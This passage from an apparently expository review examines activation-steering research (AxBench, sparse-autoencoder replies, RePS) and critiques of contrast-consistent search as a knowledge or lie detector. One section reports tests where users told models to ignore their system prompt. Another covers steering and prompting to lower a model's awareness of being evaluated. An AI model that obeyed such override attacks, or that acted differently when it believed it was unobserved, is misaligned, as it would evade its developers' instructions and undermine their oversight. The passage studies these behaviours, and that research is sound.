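All these measures describe a behaviour, a layer or a latent, so they can't be used to predict which inputs will be steered in the wrong direction. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* predicts outcomes for individual inputs, but only once steering has begun. Its classifier compares activations with and without steering over the first six tokens of an answer, then predicts whether the steering will be too weak, successful, or so strong that the answer no longer makes sense.

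When tested on concepts absent from its training data, the classifier had a macro-F1 of about 0.7, on a score that weights the three outcomes equally and has a maximum of 1. Its predictions greatly reduced the compute needed to search for a good steering strength. But it still misses many failures, and it can't make a prediction until the user has run the steered model.

A vector that works in chat may also need a different strength when the same model acts as an agent that uses tools. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured effects over a range of strengths in both settings. To reach half the full effect, Llama 3.1 8B needed about 21% more strength as an agent than in chat, while Gemma 3 12B needed about 38% less. In all five cases that Pinto could score for this, steering had a larger effect in the agent than in chat at some strengths and a smaller effect at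 others, so comparing the two settings at a single strength can be misleading.

Pinto had registered a method for forecasting these shifts. It failed on new cases, and Pinto published the failure, so the verdict is "forecast failed". For now, anyone who moves a vector from chat to an agent needs to retest it there at several strengths.

Steering more strongly doesn't reliably fix the inputs on which steering fails. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts showed no meaningful change at standard strengths. No change is a milder failure than a change in the wrong direction, so this figure isn't comparable with Braun and colleagues' one third. A multiplier of 8 almost always changed the logits, but the answers often became incoherent or drifted off topic.

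## Steering that loses to prompting: the AxBench dispute

A steering vector that works on most inputs is still of little practical use if prompting works better. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on a large scale, two months before Google DeepMind reported its harmful-request test. Prompting scored highest, and sparse autoencoders got less than a fifth of its score.

### How AxBench scores a method

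Wu and colleagues took their concepts from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists the latents of DeepMind's Gemma Scope autoencoders with machine-written labels, such as "error messages related to system calls and file operations". They sampled 500 concepts for each of two layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Because the concepts were latent labels, the autoencoders already had a latent for each one. Most rival methods had to learn each concept from up to 144 examples, half of them answers that GPT-4o-mini had written to include the concept.

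Each method then had to work the concept into answers to ten ordinary instructions. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, used five of the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept, and scored the method on the other five. GPT-4o-mini gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

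score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency), or 0 if any rating is 0

Two answers that Jørgensen and Hansen later collected show how the scoring works. A model steered towards alcohol, when asked how to say "good evening" in French, answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. It got 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so its score is 3 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. A model steered towards China, when asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, described Beijing. It got 2 for concept and 1 for fluency but 0 for instruction, so its score is 0, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 1. The rule is strict because a model that ignored the concept entirely could still get full marks on the other two ratings.

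| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (a small trained addition to the weights) | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
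| ReFT-r1 (one trained vector) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe's direction | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |

ReFT-r1 was Wu and colleagues' own new method. The paper's subtitle says that "even simple baselines" outperform sparse autoencoders. Prompting and the difference in means did, but steering with a linear probe's direction did worse than the autoencoder.

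Wu and colleagues also tried choosing the autoencoder latent that best detected each concept in the labelled examples. Average detection AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157, so a latent that responds to a concept in text doesn't necessarily make the model write about it.

They accepted that the labels partly explained the autoencoders' low scores, because Neuronpedia's labels often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract ideas. They suggested testing whether better labels would raise the scores, but didn't predict the result.

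### Picking latents that change the output

In the first reply, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (May 2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued that AxBench had steered with the wrong latents. Some latents mainly detect patterns in the model's input, others mainly affect its output, and few do both. One latent in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model responds to the word "primary". Turning it up had no useful effect, and turning it up far enough made the model repeat "school school school". Turning up a latent for "hair" in layer 22 produced a sensible sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

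To find latents of the second kind, Arad and colleagues apply the logit lens to a latent's direction, which gives the 20 words it most promotes. They turn the latent up strongly after the neutral words "In my experience," and look at whichever of the 20 now ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that word has probability *p* and rank *r* in a vocabulary of *V* words, then

output score ≈ (1 − *r*/*V*) × *p*

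If "hair" becomes the top prediction with probability 0.8, the output score is almost exactly 0.8. The test needs only one run of the model per latent and no labelled data. Arad and colleagues then dropped the latents with low output scores and ran AxBench on Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse autoencoder, rerun with all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
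| Sparse autoencoder, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as AxBench reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a nearly threefold improvement, but selection produced only part of it. At layer 31 the score rose by 0.330, but 0.247 of that came from the rerun, before they dropped any latents. They suggest the rerun may have scored higher because their instructions differed from AxBench's or because the AI judge is unstable. At layer 20, selection accounts for most of the gain.

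When Arad and colleagues drop a latent, they also drop its concept from the average, but the scores for ReFT-r1 and prompting still cover all 500 concepts. The method doesn't help someone who wants to steer towards a concept whose latent has a low output score. A fairer comparison would score every method on only the remaining concepts. Even without that correction, autoencoders reached only about half of prompting's score. The verdict on this reply is "repair on known data".

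### Better-trained vectors

The AxBench group published its own repair in the same month. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, changed how a vector learns. The trained methods in AxBench had learned to make answers containing the concept more probable. The new method, RePS, uses pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. When the vector is added, training pushes up

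Δ = β × (log-probability per token of the answer with the concept) − (log-probability per token of the ordinary answer)

The weight β is larger when the unsteered model gives the answer with the concept a low probability. Training also does the reverse, removing the vector's direction from the activations and rewarding the model for making the ordinary answer more likely than the one with the concept. In the toy model from the start, removing the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the poisoning request (3, 4, 2) leaves (0, 0, 2), which is the activation of the feeding request.

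On Gemma 2 2B, a single RePS vector beat prompting at layer 10, by 0.756 to 0.698, but lost at layer 20. LoRA trained the same way beat prompting at both layers. Prompting did better on the larger models. The best vector scored 0.892 to prompting's 1.075 on Gemma 2 9B, and 1.269 to 1.547 on Gemma 3 27B, where the test used 100 concepts and longer answers. In both cases the best vector reached a little over 80% of prompting's score.

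The new objective accounts for only part of the improvement. Wu and colleagues also varied the steering strength during training and searched widely for good settings. With those changes, a vector trained with the old objective scored 0.788 on the 9B model and 1.228 on the 27B model. This too is a fix tested on known data, since the concepts came from the AxBench lists. RePS doesn't help sparse autoencoders, because it needs labelled pairs for every concept.

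### Interpretability, sparsity and steering

In October 2025, Wang, Hu and colleagues asked in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* whether autoencoders with more accurate labels are also better at steering. They trained 90 autoencoders on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 active latents per token to about 820. They ranked the autoencoders by interpretability and by a steering score like AxBench's. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable of two randomly chosen autoencoders is also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

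The link between interpretability and steering was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders, with a correlation of 0.54 at about 50 active latents. It weakened as more latents were active and was slightly negative at 520 and 820. Wang and colleagues found that interpretability is a better guide to steering at high sparsity, not that sparser autoencoders steer better. Each sparsity level had only 15 autoencoders, and the correlation was statistically significant only at the sparsest level.

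Wang and colleagues also proposed another way to select latents. They turn a latent up and measure how much the model's confidence in its next token changes, in either direction. They compared this with the output score on new autoencoders and new sets of concepts:

| Latents used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
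| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The middle row supports Arad and colleagues' method, because another group got a clear gain from it, including on a model from a different family. The last row is harder to trust, because Wang and colleagues tried several subset sizes, some with only a few latents, and kept the one that steered best for each autoencoder. After they selected latents this way, an autoencoder's interpretability was almost useless for predicting how much the selection had improved its steering.

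### Jørgensen and Hansen's rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen ran an experiment much like the one the AxBench team had suggested. The second half of their title is "Actually, Sparse Autoencoders *can* outperform simple baselines", but in the abstract they more modestly call the work a partial rebuttal.

They replaced Neuronpedia's labels with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their own posts. For each post, they calculated the share of tokens on which a latent was active. If the share passed a threshold, they counted the latent as predicting the tag. They scored each match between a latent and a tag with a version of F1, a common measure of classification accuracy:

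F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + *w* × FP + FN)

TP is the number of tagged posts the latent picks out, FP the number of untagged posts it picks out, and FN the number of tagged posts it misses. In ordinary F1, *w* is 1. With Jørgensen and Hansen's settings, *w* is about 10 for a tag that appears on 1% of posts.

Suppose 100 posts have the tag "baseball". One latent picks out 60 of them and 2 other posts, and another picks out 90 of them and 20 others. The second latent has the higher ordinary F1 score, 0.86 to 0.74. In the adjusted version, each false alarm counts ten times as much, so the first latent scores higher, 0.67 to 0.46. Jørgensen and Hansen then discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches.

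They developed the method on layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B with seven forums, including law, physics and sports. They kept layer 17 and four other forums (chemistry, cooking, computer science and politics) out of the tuning. For each match, they steered the model on 20 instructions at 20 strengths and used cross-validation so that they never chose a strength using the same answers they scored it on.

On several forums, the autoencoders scored roughly 0.6, about the same as LoRA in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge that they still lost to prompting. The title is therefore true of the weaker baselines, such as the difference in means, but not of prompting, the simplest and strongest baseline.

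Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one steering strength for all latents, whereas they chose a strength for each. Wu and colleagues write that they also chose a strength for each concept, so this can't explain the difference. The steering method is also unlikely to explain it. Jørgensen and Hansen fixed latents at a chosen value, while AxBench's main results came from adding the latent's direction. When Wu and colleagues fixed the value instead, the average score fell from 0.165 to 0.088.

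The choice of latents and labels is a better explanation. Jørgensen and Hansen reran the test on 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia labels and got scores close to AxBench's. This is a stronger control than Arad and colleagues had, because their rerun alone had changed the scores a lot.

The new labels also made the task easier. "Baseball" is a simpler concept than many on Neuronpedia's list, and prompting scored higher with the new labels too. Jørgensen and Hansen compared their autoencoders with LoRA's old score on the old concepts, but LoRA might also have done better with the new labels. They reply that if easier labels explained all of the improvement, the gap between steering and prompting on the concept rating should have remained, and it mostly closed. This answers the objection well, but it doesn't show that autoencoders would match LoRA on the same concepts.

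They also started from the best matches they could find, whereas AxBench started from a random sample of latents. Their result shows that some latents steer well towards the concepts they represent. It is less useful to someone who needs a latent for a particular concept.

They next removed parts of the method one at a time. Dropping the output score made only a modest difference. The latents they had selected steered better than random ones even with the original Neuronpedia labels, so selection mattered as well as labelling. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (August 2026) suggests that such selection can still improve. It found that taking the latents with the highest statistical scores wasn't the best choice, and that similar latents with lower scores could steer about as well.

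Sparsity made little difference either. Drawing on Wang and colleagues, Jørgensen and Hansen had suggested that AxBench's autoencoders might have done badly because too many of their latents were active at once. Jørgensen and Hansen's main experiments used very sparse autoencoders, with about 10 active latents, but less sparse ones steered about as well. This counts against sparsity as an explanation of AxBench, but it doesn't contradict the results of Wang and colleagues, who measured whether interpretability predicts steering.

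Under the six steps, the rebuttal is a "repair on known data" because Jørgensen and Hansen published no forecast before their results. That label is a little harsh, since the held-out layer and forums make overfitting less of a concern. The method failed a harder test, a change of model. Jørgensen and Hansen report in an appendix that they couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with another group's autoencoders.

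All these scores depend on an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, whose reliability is still in doubt. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that it scored 0 even though the concept seemed obvious, such as one about a horse when the label was "cavalry". In a small trial, Danish students were more generous than the judge on some ratings, but the results showed no clear sign that the judge favoured one method over another.

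### Is prompting a fair baseline?

Jørgensen and Hansen write that prompting "can seem unfair" as a baseline because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Peng and colleagues also attributed prompting's success to this training when they argued that autoencoders are for discovery.

The objection is weak if the claim is that steering is a useful way to control a model. Anyone who could steer a chat model could also prompt it, and it doesn't matter to them why prompting works better. Jørgensen and Hansen, who partly agree, call steering with latents "controlled damage" to the model and don't recommend it for products. The objection is much stronger if the claim is only that a latent represents a concept, because a latent could do so perfectly and still steer worse than a prompt. Comparing the latent with random latents or other vectors is a better test of that claim. But sparse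 autoencoders also lost to some other vectors in AxBench, and training on instructions doesn't explain why.

The argument's explanation of why prompting wins fits the data fairly well. If it is right, prompting should improve as models get better at following instructions, but steering won't necessarily. From Gemma 2 2B to 9B, prompting's average score rose from 0.71 to 1.07, while the autoencoders' score stayed at about 0.16 or 0.17. The two models differ in more than their ability to follow instructions, so a cleaner test would run AxBench on the same model before and after instruction tuning.

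Prompting's lead isn't a fixed limit, however. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, treated a prompt as a kind of steering. They ran the same answer through a model with and without the steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt changed some tokens' activations a lot and others' hardly at all, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. They then trained a steering method to imitate the prompt by working out a separate strength for each token:

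new activation = *a* + α × ReLU(*a* · *w* + *b*) × *z*

Here *z* is the steering vector, α sets the overall strength, and training finds *w*, *b* and *z*. Heyman and Vandeputte report that this method compares favourably with prompting on two of their three benchmarks, AxBench and steering a model's persona. This is another repair, but it shows that a steering method can learn from the supposedly unfair baseline and catch up with it. The later method in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) beat the best of the other steering methods the paper tested on AxBench by 48 to 70%, but still lost to prompting there.

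### Where steering has beaten prompting

Steering most clearly beat prompting when users tried to override the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer). In their May 2025 paper on RePS, Wu and colleagues tried to suppress 20 kinds of behaviour, either with a system prompt or by steering with a negative strength. Without an attack, prompting suppressed them better. When users told the model to ignore its system prompt, steering scored 0.870 and prompting 0.427 on Gemma 3 12B, and 0.734 and 0.275 on the 27B model. Prompting did worse on larger models, which Wu and colleagues attributed to their being better at following instructions, including the attacker's. On the two smaller models, whether steering beat prompting depended on the layer. Against a different attack, which filled the prompt with examples of disobedience, steering did about as well as a system prompt placed after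 the user's message.

Steering's other wins over prompting depend on the task. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports the same steering scores as Bas and Novak's study and compares them with prompting. On Llama 3.1 8B, prompting scored 87.9 out of 100 for personality traits, about three points below steering, but 89.1 for imitating public figures, nearly 38 points above steering. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports that its method did better than prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion, on all three models tested.

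In a direct comparison, prompting worked better than steering at lowering a model's awareness that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that produces a marker more often when a prompt looks like a test. Telling the model that it was not in an evaluation brought the marker close to zero on every dataset, and steering vectors did less well. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. Steering seems suited to this task because a model may not believe a prompt that says the situation is real. Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 for this purpose, as an earlier section described, but that doesn't show that steering was better than a prompt.

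*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that steering could make three models more likely to mention being tested, but steering in the opposite direction didn't reliably make them less likely to mention it. Most of the models hardly ever mentioned it without steering, so there was little to reduce.

None of the replies to AxBench named any of the tasks steering won before the results were known, so no defender earns a "forecast passed" for them. The AxBench paper came closest to a forecast. It listed jailbreaks as a weakness of prompting in January 2025, four months before the same group tested steering against them, but it didn't predict that steering would resist them better. None of steering's wins came from a sparse autoencoder.

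## Contrast-consistent search: the critique and its forecasts

Both sides of the dispute over contrast-consistent search (CCS) made forecasts, and a sceptic tested one of them within weeks. Defenders of steering, by contrast, made almost no checkable forecasts.

People who train a model by rating its answers can only reward answers that look true to them. A model with more accurate information than its raters may therefore learn to repeat what they already believe. Burns and colleagues tried instead to extract that information from the model's activations, without using human labels or the model's own answers.

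### How CCS works

CCS starts from contrast pairs and subtracts the average activation for each kind of answer. In the toy model, this put the true statements about cats and snakes at (0, 1, 0) and the false ones at (0, −1, 0). CCS then trains a linear probe on these activations. An ordinary probe would learn from labels which statements are true. CCS relies on two facts about truth instead. If "Yes" is right then "No" is wrong, so their probabilities should add up to 1. And one of the two should be clearly right, so the probe should be confident. For each question, training tries to reduce

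loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

where *p*⁺ is the probe's output for the "Yes" version and *p*⁻ its output for the "No" version. The first term is the consistency loss and the second is the confidence loss.

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The consistency loss is (0.9 − (1 − 0.2))² = 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.05. Both terms are needed because a probe could get the consistency loss alone to zero by outputting 0.5 for everything, or the confidence loss alone to zero by outputting 0 for everything.

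To answer a question, CCS averages two estimates of the probability that "Yes" is right:

*p̃* = ½ [*p*⁺ + (1 − *p*⁻)]

In the example this is ½ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction represents truth. In the toy model, the weights (0, 4, 0) assign a probability of 0.98 to true statements and 0.02 to false ones. The weights (0, −4, 0) do the reverse, and both have a loss of about 0.0003. Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation scored higher on the test data, though they also described a way to choose without labels. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that CCS still requires people to build datasets with clear positive and negative cases.

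### The original results and what Burns hoped for

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, with tasks such as judging film reviews and answering questions about a passage. They averaged the results over five models, leaving out a sixth because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

| Method | Uses labels? | Accuracy | Typical variation between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
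| Asking the model | No | 62.8% | 6.9 |
| Asking the model, adjusted so that it gives each answer equally often | No | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| CCS | No | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Top principal component | No | 70.1% | 4.1 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 83.7% | 2.4 |

CCS beat the better prompting method by 4 points, about a quarter of the gap between that method and a probe trained with labels. It also depended less on the wording of the prompt.

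Burns and colleagues then tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with questions that had wrong answers. Most models weren't affected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seemed able to find what a model knows even when its answers are wrong. However, they noticed that examples with correct answers had a similar effect on UnifiedQA, so the unusual format may have lowered its accuracy more than the false content did.

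In the table, the top principal component did almost as well as CCS. That component is the direction along which the differences between "Yes" and "No" activations vary most, and finding it doesn't involve the consistency loss. Scott Emmons pointed out in 2023 that most of CCS's performance therefore seemed to come from the contrast pairs.

Burns explained in December 2022 how CCS might help with models that know more than any human. Such a model would probably represent both what a human would say and what it believed itself, and CCS might find either. But Burns expected there to be only a few "truth-like" features, so researchers could list them and work out which one was the model's own belief. For example, on a question that no human can answer, the feature for human opinion should be close to 50%, while the feature for the model's own belief might be far from 50%. Burns usually imagined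 between two and eight candidates, but thought that even 1,024 might be manageable.

Burns was clear that the paper hadn't shown that CCS could separate a model's beliefs from human opinion, recover superhuman knowledge or catch a model that was actively lying. In a discussion with another researcher, Burns estimated a 75–80% chance that future models would represent the truth of statements beyond human knowledge much as current models represent familiar truths, or that it would be easy to make them do so. This is a forecast, but it has no date, and Burns thought there was no good way to test it yet.

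### Why the loss doesn't single out knowledge

CCS depends on the idea that few features of a model besides truth are consistent in the required way. In December 2023, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had hoped to build a deception detector with CCS, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly.

Take any such property *h*, for instance whether a question has more than ten words. Let *h* be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and consider a probe with these outputs:

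*p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*

For a long question, the outputs are 1 and 0. The consistency loss is zero because they add up to 1, and the confidence loss is zero because the smaller one is 0. The averaged answer is ½ (1 + 1) = 1. For a short question, the outputs are 0 and 1, both losses are zero, and the averaged answer is 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss even though its answers depend only on question length.

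A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Wherever a probe's answer differs from the one we want, we can replace both outputs by 1 minus their value. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer but leaves the consistency loss at 0.01. The original confidence loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01, because it favours low outputs for no good reason. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this bias, and with the corrected loss the original and altered probes score exactly the same. Any probe can therefore be turned into one that gives any set of answers without changing the corrected loss.

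The theorems prove only that such probes exist. They don't prove that a linear probe can produce these outputs, or that training would find such a probe rather than a probe for truth. Whether CCS finds knowledge still depends on which features are easiest to find in a particular model, and establishing that takes experiments.

### Bananas, sheds and XOR

Farquhar and colleagues got CCS to sort film reviews by whether the prompt ended in "Banana" or "Shed", a word chosen at random. This seems impossible at first because both halves of a contrast pair end in the same word. A probe that simply detected "Banana" would give both halves the same output, so its consistency loss would be 1, the worst possible.

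The probe can learn a combination instead. XOR, short for "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two things is true. To keep the example simple, suppose one half of each pair contains "True" and the other "False". The probe outputs 1 if the text ends in "Banana" XOR contains "False":

| Text | Ends in "Banana"? | Contains "False"? | Probe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| … True. Banana | Yes | No | 1 |
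| … False. Banana | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| … True. Shed | No | No | 0 |
| … False. Shed | No | Yes | 1 |

In each pair, one output is 1 and the other is 0, so the loss is zero. The averaged answer is ½ (1 + 1) = 1 for the "Banana" pair and ½ (0 + 0) = 0 for the "Shed" pair. So the final classifier detects bananas, although the probe inside it doesn't.

Subtracting the averages doesn't prevent this, because it removes only what all the "True" versions have in common. If half the prompts end in each word, the XOR is 1 for half the "True" versions and half the "False" ones. Its average is the same in both groups, so subtraction leaves the difference intact.

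Removing all such XOR combinations from the activations wouldn't help, because truth is one of them. A completed film-review prompt is correct if the review is positive XOR the completion is "negative". CCS has to find this XOR rather than the one about bananas, but its loss doesn't distinguish them.

### Opinions, prompt wording and simple clustering

Farquhar and colleagues also ran a more realistic test than adding "Banana" to the end of half the prompts. They added the opinion of Alice, a character described as an expert on film reviews, and chose at random whether she thought the review was positive. On Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, CCS learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. On a model trained to follow instructions, they had to repeat the opinion several times to get a similarly clear result.

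This doesn't prove that CCS found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Alice's opinion and the answer in the prompt each contained "positive" or "negative", and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe might only have detected whether the two words matched.

A third experiment avoided the problem by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. The prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic. She sorted them correctly unless they were about a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values. All the probes still did well on other topics. Two simpler methods, the top principal component and k-means clustering, mostly gave the correct topic.

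The accuracy of CCS also depended on the wording of ordinary instructions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common myths, accuracy on Chinchilla was poor with a standard prompt. It improved when the prompt described a Professor Smith who interpreted questions literally, and also when the prompt gave similar instructions without mentioning a professor. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a detector of knowledge shouldn't be sensitive to such details. This is weaker evidence than the other experiments, partly because the effect was less consistent on the other models. Burns and colleagues had also said that CCS works only if the model actively evaluates whether a statement is true, and a request to read it literally might make the model do so.

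Finally, they compared CCS with the simpler methods on unmodified prompts. K-means, which sorts activations into groups of similar ones, did about as well as CCS on Chinchilla. Its average was often higher, and its results varied much less from run to run. In every case, CCS and the top principal component also agreed on individual questions more often than their accuracy alone would explain, which suggests that they were detecting much the same thing. For comparison, two methods that are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes should agree on 68% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

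These results contradict Burns and colleagues' explanation that CCS works because truth is consistent in a way that few other features are. They don't contradict the reported accuracy, since CCS still did well on most ordinary prompts, but they do make the method hard to trust on new data. Nobody would add "Banana" by accident, but the questions might happen to start with either "What" or "Why", and the researchers might not notice.

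### The critics' probabilities

Five of the six critics also gave probabilities. They thought it more than 95% likely that CCS wouldn't directly help anyone carry out a plan for aligning AI, and 70% likely that the wider family of unsupervised methods based on consistency wouldn't either. The lower figure makes sense because the theorems apply only to the CCS loss, and a later method could use a stricter loss.

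The critics still expected stricter methods to have problems. Burns had predicted a small number of truth-like features, but they thought a capable model would represent the beliefs of many others, such as political groups, famous people and other AIs. These beliefs would also be consistent, so more consistency conditions wouldn't separate them from the model's own. The critics admitted they had no solid evidence against Burns on the number of features.

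One of their experiments looked for evidence that CCS was finding the beliefs of people who held a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs. They wrote statements that implied that stance, but got inconsistent probes with low accuracy. They suggested that their hypothesis might be wrong, that Chinchilla might be too weak, that their code might have a bug, that there might be no reliable direction to find, or that the probes had failed to generalize from the training statements to the test statements. They confirmed only the last explanation.

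After the experiment, most of the critics still thought their hypothesis was 90–95% likely to be right, and one said 75%, all lower than before. They hadn't published a prediction beforehand, so the result doesn't count as a failed forecast. But their verdict here is "reinterpretation only", the same as for a defender who explained away a disappointing result with a list of possible causes. They deserve credit for publishing the result and lowering their confidence.

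They also listed three things that would substantially change their minds about consistency-based methods:

- evidence from inside a model that it encodes its own knowledge differently from the knowledge of characters it simulates
- an unsupervised loss with a strong logical argument that it will identify the model's own knowledge
- an objective way to tell whether the model's own knowledge is among the features a method has found

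Most of the replies to negative results on sparse autoencoders and steering had no such list. The first item is the easiest to check because it describes an experimental finding, whereas people could argue indefinitely about whether a logical argument is strong enough. The probabilities are harder to score because the critics gave no date and didn't define "directly helpful". How the forecasts fared therefore depends on how one judges later methods, which the next section covers.

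### A forecast about XOR

The explanation of the banana result surprisingly requires the model to represent the XOR of "ends in Banana" and "contains False" along a third direction. If the model stored only the two features, each along its own direction, the four kinds of text would form the corners of a square. The texts for which the XOR is true would be at opposite corners, and a linear probe could not learn the XOR because no straight line separates them from the other two.

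Sam Marks, who had spent a lot of time examining how models represent true and false statements, doubted that they did this. Rohin Shah, one of the critics, replied that they did in the banana experiment, and that the team had seen it in unpublished plots. Shah guessed that the same thing would turn up with other features, but said that it wouldn't always hold, that models were messy, and that the team hadn't investigated it.

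Marks thought it would be "shocking" if this were generally true of current models, partly because it seemed to imply that linear probes should fail on new data. Suppose a model stores *a*, *b* and *a* XOR *b* along three separate directions, as 1 for yes and −1 for no, and we train a probe to detect *a* on examples where *b* is always "no". There the XOR is the same as *a*, so the probe gives both directions equal weight, and every example scores 2 or −2. When *b* is "yes", the XOR is the opposite of *a*. The two directions cancel out, so every example scores 0 and the probe is useless. Real probes often do better than this when the data change.

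Marks then ran the experiment to prove Shah wrong, and reported it in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (Marks, 2024). The experiment used Meta's LLaMA-2-13B and simple statements about cities, such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand." Half the statements started with "Alice:" and the other half with "Bob:". Half contained the word "not", and some were true and others false. Marks trained linear probes on the layer 14 activations at the final full stop, using 80% of the statements, and tested them on the rest.

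The important test was "starts with Alice" XOR "contains not", because a model has no obvious reason to compute it. The probes for this and every other XOR that Marks tried were perfectly or nearly perfectly accurate. The others included versions with the name at the end, and random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

Marks also grouped the statements by whether they contained "not" and subtracted each group's average activation from the activations in that group, much as CCS does with "Yes" and "No". A linear probe could then no longer detect "not" by itself, but it could still detect the XOR of "not" and "Alice". The explanation of the banana result depends on the XOR remaining detectable after this subtraction.

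Marks announced the outcome on 3 January 2024: "Rohin was right and I was wrong." Shah's guess that the pattern would recur is therefore rated "forecast passed", and Marks's expectation that it wouldn't is rated "forecast failed". The banana case itself doesn't count as a forecast by Shah, since the team had already seen the plots, but the pairs of features that Marks chose were new. The check is also more convincing because Marks was a sceptic who had every reason to look for a failure and had said beforehand how surprising a success would be.

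If the result had a probability of 0.7 under Shah's view and 0.05 under Marks's, the likelihood ratio would be 14, and someone who started out undecided between them would end up 93% confident in Shah's view. The numbers are invented, but the ratio is much higher than most forecasts in these disputes could produce, because here the two sides expected opposite results.

The forecast was modest, though, and the evidence came mostly from one model. A commenter tried a different model with two features, "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes detected each feature with over 90% accuracy but their XOR with at most 75%. A probe can reach 75% without any representation of XOR by detecting whether at least one feature is present, which gives the right answer for three of the four combinations. The commenter called this result preliminary.

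### Why models might represent XORs

To test whether any large network would contain such combinations by accident, Marks shuffled the model's weights. This destroyed what the model had learned but kept many of the weights' statistical properties. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", since each word had its own fixed starting activation. But the probe for their XOR did no better than the 75% baseline, so the original result seems to depend on something the model learned.

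Some of the probes on the shuffled model scored below 50%, which made a commenter suspicious of the data. The cause was probably the way Marks had divided a small dataset. If exactly half the statements about India are true and the training set happens to contain more of the true ones, the test set must contain more of the false ones. A probe that learns to associate India with truth will then do worse than chance. Marks ran a larger test with 10,000 texts, and the very low scores disappeared.

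Another commenter simulated small random networks and found that XORs appeared by accident only when the input contained many copies of the same information. Real models contain a lot of repetition, so the result with shuffled weights is evidence against XORs arising by accident but doesn't rule it out.

Marks leaned towards a different explanation, that a probe can assemble an XOR from features the model computes for other reasons. Suppose a model represents "first name is Michael", "last name is Jordan" and, because it is useful, "is Michael Jordan". With 1 for yes and 0 for no,

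*a* XOR *b* = *a* + *b* − 2 × (*a* AND *b*)

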